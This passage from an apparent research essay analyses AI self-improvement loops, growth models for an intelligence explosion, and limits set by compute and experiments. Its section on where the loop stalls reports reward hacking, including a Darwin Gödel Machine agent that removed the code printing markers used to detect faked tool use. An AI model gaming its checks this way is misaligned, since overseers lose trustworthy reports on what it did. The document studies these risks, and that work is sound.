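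The two older systems improved greatly on SWE-bench Pro, where they were tested on the same 60 problems used during their self-modification, and hardly at all elsewhere. Most of the gain on Pro probably came from repairing faults in the starting agent that mattered especially there, rather than from fitting to those problems, because ELITE gained almost as much on Pro without receiving any results. ELITE's gains over the starting agent on the other two benchmarks are better evidence of general improvement, but they are much smaller, at 9.3 and 5.3 points.

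### Changing the model as well

None of these agents changed the language model's parameters. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a model trained to write its own updates. Given a passage of text, SEAL writes a list of statements that follow from it and trains on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop rewards updates that lead to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write better training material for itself.

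Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding SEAL's own material raised this to 47%, slightly more than adding material from the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, the model chose its training settings for visual puzzles and solved them in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The 72.5% figure covers only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

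Testing one update took SEAL 30 to 45 seconds, which is fast for a change to parameters but slow for a method that needs thousands of trials. SEAL also tended to forget what it had learned earlier. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to SEAL having no check on what an update overwrites, and adds one. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL could choose its training data and some settings, but not the rule for turning them into new parameters.

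Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that has improved the training and hardware of the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses Gemini models to alter the better ones, and scores the results automatically. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user normally supplies the scoring program. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule work in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, and engineers could verify that the new circuit still worked correctly. It is much easier to prove that a narrow change like this is correct than to prove the same of a change to a whole agent.

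AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Google DeepMind reports that such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Gemini thus helps to train its successor, but each round of improvement has to wait for the next Gemini, and the measured gain from this one was small. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, July 2026) reported that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself.

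### Whether the improver improves

An agent can get better at a task, such as writing poetry, without getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by working only on programming, since an agent that programs better should also be better at changing its own program.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built programs that can edit both the part of themselves that does a task and the part that proposes changes. They first evolved these "hyperagents" to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the part that proposes changes and gave it 50 attempts at a new task, building a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best grader's accuracy was typically 63%. The unevolved version made no progress, and neither did agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine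 that the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two tasks.

The evolved hyperagents had built themselves a record of past scores and a memory of what they had tried, both of which are useful for improving almost anything. When the researchers transferred only the part that proposes changes, accuracy still reached 62%. This is the clearest evidence so far of a system acquiring a general skill at improvement. The size of the gain is misleading, though, since the initial grader scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

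The evidence for compounding is much weaker. After 200 rounds in which every part could change, hyperagents with previous experience reached 64% and those that started fresh reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People had also fixed the rules for testing agents and choosing parents. *Hyperagents* says the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Where the loop stalls

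A system that selects for high scores will also select for ways of cheating. One of EURISKO's rules soon earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. More recently, in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers rewarded agents for no longer faking tool use, which they detected through special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers. Such cheating does more damage in a self-modification loop than in a single test because later versions inherit it.

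Good tests are scarce outside programming and mathematics. Schlak quotes Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI: "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". Yang argues that the loop may stop after one cycle if a system cannot verify whether its changes are good.

Useful proposals can also run out. In one ELITE run, the first successful change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. By then only eight of the 60 problems remained unsolved, so the test left little room for further gains. When Ren and colleagues started with a better agent and the language model Claude Opus 5.5, progress was more even. The first successful change added 1.6 points, and the next five added ten. Neither run lasted long enough to show whether the system would have found a new kind of improvement.

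Cost limits the loop most when a system retrains its language model instead of only changing the code around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems. They also wanted agents to retrain their own language models, but left this out because it needed too much computing. If each of their 80 versions had required a new model that cost $10 million to train, the training alone would have cost $800 million.

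A system can save money by judging changes without running full tests. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a language model compare changes in pairs and pick the better one. Ren and colleagues tried a similar method in a single run and got 85% on SWE-bench Pro, but the score on Polyglot fell from 64% to 46%. They also found that ELITE did not need test problems, but removing its basic checks that a new version runs eliminated the whole gain.

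### Whether a system has to understand itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that these failures have a common cause. They begin with a puzzle the mathematician John von Neumann considered in the 1940s, which is why machines usually make things simpler than themselves while living things have offspring at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann thought that below a critical level of complexity, each generation would be simpler than the last. To get above that level, a machine would need a stored description of itself that it could both follow and copy.

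The 2026 paper proposes a similar threshold for self-improvement. Above it, a system has an adequate description of the part of itself it is changing and can simulate a change before making it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own complete code and compute with it, and the researchers use this result to construct a program that examines and rewrites itself. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it would be an improvement. In their view, present language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning they can monitor some of what they do but lack full access to the parameters and processes behind it.

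The mathematics proves that a self-examining program can exist, but not that gains must stop compounding without one, and the researchers present that threshold as a hypothesis. Software can easily gain access to its own description, since an agent with the right permissions could open the file that holds its parameters, but predicting the effects of changing them is hard.

Testing can replace accurate self-knowledge. Evolution produced human intelligence even though no animal along the way understood its own DNA, but it took an enormous number of trials. Self-knowledge therefore seems to be less a requirement than a way to reduce the number of tests. Suppose that one of 100 proposed architectures is a real advance and that each takes two months to test at full size. Testing them one at a time in random order would take over eight years on average to find the good one, while a system that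 understood itself well enough to pick it out beforehand would need only two months to test it.

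## How growth equations turn into a length of time

A system that picks out a good design in two months instead of eight years also has a better successor at work on the next design sooner. To turn this feedback into a length of time, economists and AI researchers use equations in which the rate of improvement depends on how capable the system already is. The simplest is

dA/dt = kA^p

A is capability, t is time in years, and k sets the overall speed. The growth exponent p sets how strongly capability affects its own growth. If p is 0, A gains the same amount every year. If p is 1, A gains the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage rises every year.

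A small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p), so adding up the small gains gives the time needed to get from A₀ to A₁:

t = ∫ dA/(kA^p), from A₀ to A₁

This works out as

t = (A₁^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (k(1 − p)), if p is not 1

t = ln(A₁/A₀) / k, if p is 1

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Gain in A | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
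| Thousandfold | 61 years | 6.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Millionfold | About 2,000 years | 13.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 2 years |

All three versions start at the same rate of growth and take fairly similar times to make the first tenfold gain, but their times differ more after that. With p at 1.5, going from a thousandfold gain to a millionfold gain takes only 22 days, and A becomes infinite at exactly two years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach that point. The equation may still describe a long stretch of growth before some limit slows it, as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

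Whether p is above or below 1 determines how growth behaves in the long run, but it makes less difference over a limited range. A thousandfold gain takes 10 years with p at 0.9 and 5 years with p at 1.1. The constant k matters just as much here, since doubling it halves all the times in the table.

### Where the exponent comes from

The most common way to estimate p uses a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He designed it for the technology of a whole economy, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

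(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% when research effort stays the same.

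In Jones's economy people do the research, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. If AI does the research, the supply of researchers grows as the AI improves. Let A be the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research labour it provides for a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Research effort is then I = C · A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

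dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the original growth equation with k = θC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β, so the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a different number, the returns to research r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They explain it with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After 2 papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and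 if the pattern continues, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

To connect r with λ and β, suppose research effort grows by a steady percentage each year. In Jones's equation, A can also grow at a steady rate only if A^(−β) · I^λ stays constant, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as I. Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as I, so

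r = λ/β

and r passes 1 at exactly the point where p does. But r alone does not determine how fast growth is. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2 but p is only 1.1. In the example with k at 1 per year, a thousandfold gain takes 1.9 years in one case and 5 in the other.

Eth and Davidson ignore crowding in their worked times, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. They assume for illustration that the first doubling takes a month once AI has taken over all the research. Continuing their calculation to ten doublings, or a gain of 1,024 times, gives these results:

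| r | p | Second doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 41 days | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 22 days | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.67 | 19 days | 2.7 months |

Even slowing progress can be fast for a while. With r at 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

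We can estimate r before AI takes over research if we compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Erdil and his colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did this for five kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson added a rough figure for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
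| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI because it uses similar neural networks. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Its estimate of r ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

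Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess, where the data are best. The developers of the chess program Stockfish measure the gain from each update and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. In the other four fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which amounts to a single data point. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is possible. It also relies on the number of tests as a measure of effort, and that number depends on computing power as well as people.

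Choosing a measure of effort is difficult in every field. For chess, someone could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower count usually grows faster, which makes r look smaller. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. More worryingly, Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than a model in which λ is 0, meaning that effort makes no difference. That would be absurd as a description of research, so the result mainly shows how little can be learned from the data.

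Eth and Davidson adjust these estimates upwards because the historical figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and count savings in computing power but not new abilities. Correcting each omission could double r, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, while Eth and Davidson's calculation assumes a fixed amount. In the table of doublings, this range corresponds to times from 85 years to just over three months. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that software improvements alone would make progress accelerate, if people do not intervene to slow it.

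Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out similar adjustments one at a time.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Start with Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for computing power for experiments that no longer grows | 3 |
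| Allow for having no larger computers on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Only the starting figure is a direct estimate of r, and the other steps rely heavily on judgement. The increases and reductions are all large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1, so slightly different judgements would have put the central estimate below 1.

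Their model also divides research into labour and experiments, with labour getting a share α (alpha). This changes the growth exponent to p = 1 + λα − β. With their central values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, p is 1.05, and each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take 8.6 months, compared with 10 months under ordinary exponential growth. At these values the feedback adds little speed, and most of the speed would come from how fast research was already going when the AI took over. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, which would slow progress further.

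Other estimates vary widely. Bloom and his colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the American economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their calculation. Davidson had earlier estimated about 7 for computer hardware, though he and Eth think this may be too high. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the returns at AI companies below 1 after allowing for limited computing power. It recommends direct tests, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers.

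Growth could still accelerate if the value for software were below 1, because better AI could also improve other technologies and earn money to pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A simple simulation in which AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors reached a singularity within six years.

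### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord showed in August 2026 that this results from the choice of equation. He replaced kA^p with an unspecified function f(A) and worked out two conditions:

- Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit.
- A becomes infinite in finite time only if ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity, is finite. (In both cases f(A) must also stay above zero, or growth would stop.)

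Some functions meet only the condition for outpacing exponentials. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Its solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2.718, it initially grows at the same rate as in the examples with k at 1 per year. A thousandfold gain takes 2.1 years and a millionfold gain takes 2.7. After 7.7 years A has grown by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but it remains finite at every time t.

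This equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and, because they learned from one another, each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same equation, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that only a narrow range of functions behave this way, and that crowding or harder ideas could easily push growth out of that range. His argument becomes much stronger once he drops the assumption that improvement is continuous.

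### Generation time

AI systems improve in steps, because a new training method does not help with research until someone has trained a model with it. If each cycle adds A² to A, a starting value of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At three months per cycle, A is more than a thousand times its starting value after a year and more than three million times after 15 months. The continuous version of this rule would reach infinity after the length of one cycle, but the stepwise version never does, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

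A singularity is therefore possible only if the cycles themselves get shorter. Ord writes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the generation times, and proves that A becomes infinite in finite time if, and only if, both of these hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles.
2. A passes every finite level if there are enough cycles.

Fast growth in A cannot produce a singularity if the cycles shorten too slowly. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and adding only 1/n to A in each cycle is enough for a singularity.

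The time needed to double capability ten times depends heavily on whether the generation time stays constant or shrinks. If each doubling takes three months, ten take 30 months. If the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first ten take just under six months and the next ten take about four hours.

Nobody could train and test ten new systems in four hours, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. The fastest cycles, such as rewriting the code around a model, change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too. The slowest cycle he mentions, replacing the machines that print advanced chips, takes decades.

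A lower limit on generation time changes the later doublings most. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last until doublings take a week, and then they get no shorter. The first ten take about seven months instead of six, but the next ten take ten weeks instead of four hours. Once doublings stop getting shorter, growth is exponential, though still extremely fast. Ord similarly expects growth in an intelligence explosion to start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the cycle, continue at a steady exponential rate, and level off as the system approaches some limit on its abilities.

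Shorter training runs are one way the cycle might speed up. Eth and Davidson point out that if the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, any number would fit into eight months. But an efficiency gain used to shorten training cannot also be used to train a larger model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that research speed would normally double after about five doublings of software, and that the need to shorten training would raise this to six. When they added this to their simulations, the results hardly changed. Ord's objection concerns a later stage, when training cannot be shortened any further.

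His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. A measure of AI capability whose monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never become infinite, though its first few months might look like the approach to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. The absence of a singularity does not reassure him, since research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

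### Earlier models

The example in which each doubling takes half as long as the last goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Computers were then doubling in speed about every two years, and Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI running on those computers did the work of improving them. In Ord's account of the model, the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

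In Jones's terms, Solomonoff's model has λ at 1 and β at 0, which makes p equal to 2. It assumes that faster researchers lose nothing to crowding or delays and that chips never get harder to improve. In practice, chipmakers have needed more and more researchers and money to keep up the pace of improvement. Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even without repeated doubling. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the total time is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, or about 1.64 times the length of the first cycle. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

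Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is a useful reminder that a takeoff can speed up because effort increases or because the problems get easier. The ratio alone predicts nothing, since any rate of progress fits some value of recalcitrance. Jones's more definite claim is that difficulty follows a power of A, and researchers can at least try to measure the exponent.

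Yudkowsky asked in 2013 what returns a system gets from "cognitive reinvestment", meaning using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. In his pessimistic case, w units of mental work improve a system by log w. With base-10 logarithms, a million units give an improvement of 6. If the system adds those 6 units to the original million and tries again, it gets 6.000003, so reinvestment has achieved almost nothing and further rounds will not help.

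This "fizzle" is more severe than the one in Eth and Davidson's model. When r is below 1 in their equation, progress keeps slowing, but A still passes every level eventually. In Yudkowsky's example, the level approaches a fixed ceiling. By Ord's theorem, that ceiling would rule out a singularity however short the cycles became.

Yudkowsky leaned towards high returns. One of his reasons was that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence had not become drastically harder to find. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. The evidence is also indirect, because a change that is easy for natural selection to find may be hard for an engineer, and vice versa. He gave no number for the returns, but proposed that people on each side write down their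 assumed curve and say which past events would count against it, so that they could use history to rule out some of the curves. The estimates of r are a step in that direction, though only for software.

### What a thousandfold gain would mean

All these equations give the time to reach some level of A, but in models of AI research A usually measures efficiency, so a thousandfold gain means the same computers can run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each about as capable as the original. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. If λ is 0.6, the larger team would do research only about 63 times as fast (1,000^0.6), before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

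More researchers cannot always replace better ones. In 1999, world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from strong young players. A huge team of human-level AIs might outperform every human organisation at work that divides easily into parts, but might still fail at problems that need an idea none of its members could have. Ord regards models of efficiency as roughly a lower limit, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

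Eth and Davidson include such improvements by definition. They count a new ability as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This puts all improvements on a single scale of usefulness for AI research. A system could score extremely well on that scale without being a superintelligence, because it could still be mediocre at medicine or history. For the conversion, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the efficiency of training is worth about two doublings of software, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5.

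They also quote AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If he is right, a large enough gain in efficiency would also raise intelligence, though a thousandfold gain would raise it much less than a millionfold one.

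Even a direct measure of ability can mislead. Computers' chess ratings have risen in a roughly straight line, but because the rating scale is logarithmic, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord gives another example, the average time a machine works before making a mistake. A system that does one task an hour fails about every 100 hours at 99% reliability and about every 1,000 hours at 99.9%. At 100% the time between failures is infinite, so this measure can reach a singularity when the system has only become perfect at one kind of task.

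Nobody knows which level of A counts as superintelligence, and how much this matters depends on p. If the true requirement is a millionfold gain instead of a thousandfold one, and k is 1 per year, the extra time is 22 days when p is 1.5, about seven years when p is 1, and more than 1,900 years when p is 0.5.

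## What sets the pace: computing power, experiments and contact with the world

In the growth equations, a constant and an exponent stand in for everything that takes time in AI research. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a shortage of researchers is unlikely to hold it up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so this computing power could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. But the AI researchers would have no more chips than before, a large training run would still take months, and cells in a laboratory would grow no faster.

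### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training models that use them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share those machines, most of them would be waiting to run experiments, and any chip running one of them couldn't be used for experiments.

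How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips per researcher, and wages then double relative to the price of chips. The laboratory will want 2^σ times as many chips per researcher, which is 400 if σ is 2 but only 141 if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, the number stays at 100, because more of one input is useless without more of the other.

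The usual formula for the speed of research is then

F = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is computing power and L is research labour, both starting at 1. Here is what happens when labour increases and computing power doesn't:

| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
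| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Below 1, there is a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of computing and the amount of it used for research. They checked how much the ratio of computing to staff rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

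The basic version of the estimate gave a σ of 2.58. Computing had become far cheaper, and the companies had used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing and people can easily replace each other.

The other version assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the largest current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated how many such experiments a company could afford by dividing its research computing by the computing used for training. Models had grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, although negative values are impossible in the model.

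The two results have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, fixed computing power puts no ceiling on research effort, and progress accelerates whenever the returns to research are above 1. If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

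Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that research computing was nine times training computing for the same company and year, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. The error would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but a constant ratio also implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The second version therefore depends on a quantity that nobody measured, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption could be badly wrong. In the first version, σ fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently. They have since worked with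 Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive.

### The case for a software-only explosion

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, Epoch AI had used a σ of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. The research organisation Forethought replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One of its arguments is that researchers need computing power only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, so the input assumed to be fixed grows too.

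A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the size of these experiments grows in step with the models. Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet software kept improving. This is a good argument against a σ near 0, but larger computers may have produced some of that improvement. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but fairly small ones when it is low.

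Small experiments can also reveal how large models will behave. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The manufacturing figure comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold and there were more workers but not cleverer ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times as fast.

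Forethought gives more weight to two other arguments. The first is that some ways of improving AI, such as writing better software to surround a model, may need few large experiments. The second is that figures from manufacturing imply ceilings that seem implausibly low. At a σ of 0.7, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about five times. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would hold back only the later stages. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. If σ is 0.83, however, the ceiling matters fairly early. A thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research 10 times, compared with 32 times if σ were 1. A 100,000-fold increase would speed it up 20 times, compared with 316.

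OpenAI's researchers do not yet seem to regard computing power as a strict limit. In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they were asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. That is a strikingly large share to trade for extra labour, but the question concerned a modest change from today's levels, so the answers are weak evidence about a thousandfold change.

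Current agents also lack good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covered only one technique, but more computing power alone would probably not have closed the gap.

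### Training runs, chips and power

The largest training runs can take three months or more. Suppose a generation of AI takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, and if AI makes it 100 times faster, to 3.1. Even instant research would leave a cycle of three months, a quarter of the original length.

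A company can shorten a training run if it accepts a smaller gain from increasing the model's size. For example, Eth and Davidson describe a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could split between a run a third as long and a tenfold gain for a larger model. The present length of runs is partly a business decision, and a company whose models became outdated within weeks would choose shorter ones. It could also keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, though Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far methods for doing this can go. A simple model that Eth and Davidson cite suggests that retraining would multiply the time from the first fully automated AI research to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three.

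Chips and power stations take years to plan and build. A software-only explosion would use existing chips, so a shortage of new chips could not delay it. But if software gains dwindled, progress would slow towards the rate at which companies add hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 5.8 years. Computing power for training has grown faster, at four to five times a year since 2010. It cannot keep doing so indefinitely if the supply of chips grows more slowly. Electricity, investment and the size of the economy may all slow the growth in computing power.

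### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because many of the necessary experiments have not taken place. Cells take days, months or years to give a result, and greater intelligence does not speed up their metabolism. Similarly, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

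Kelly argues that simulation does not fully remove this limit, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Someone then has to check against the real process that the omission did not matter, and that check can go no faster than the process itself. He expects a simulation of every molecule in a human body to run more slowly than the body. He accepts that AI will greatly accelerate science, but not that the results will be instant.

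One reply is that existing data contain answers nobody has extracted. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. No one had connected the two findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. On a much larger scale, DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on about 170,000 that laboratories had already measured.

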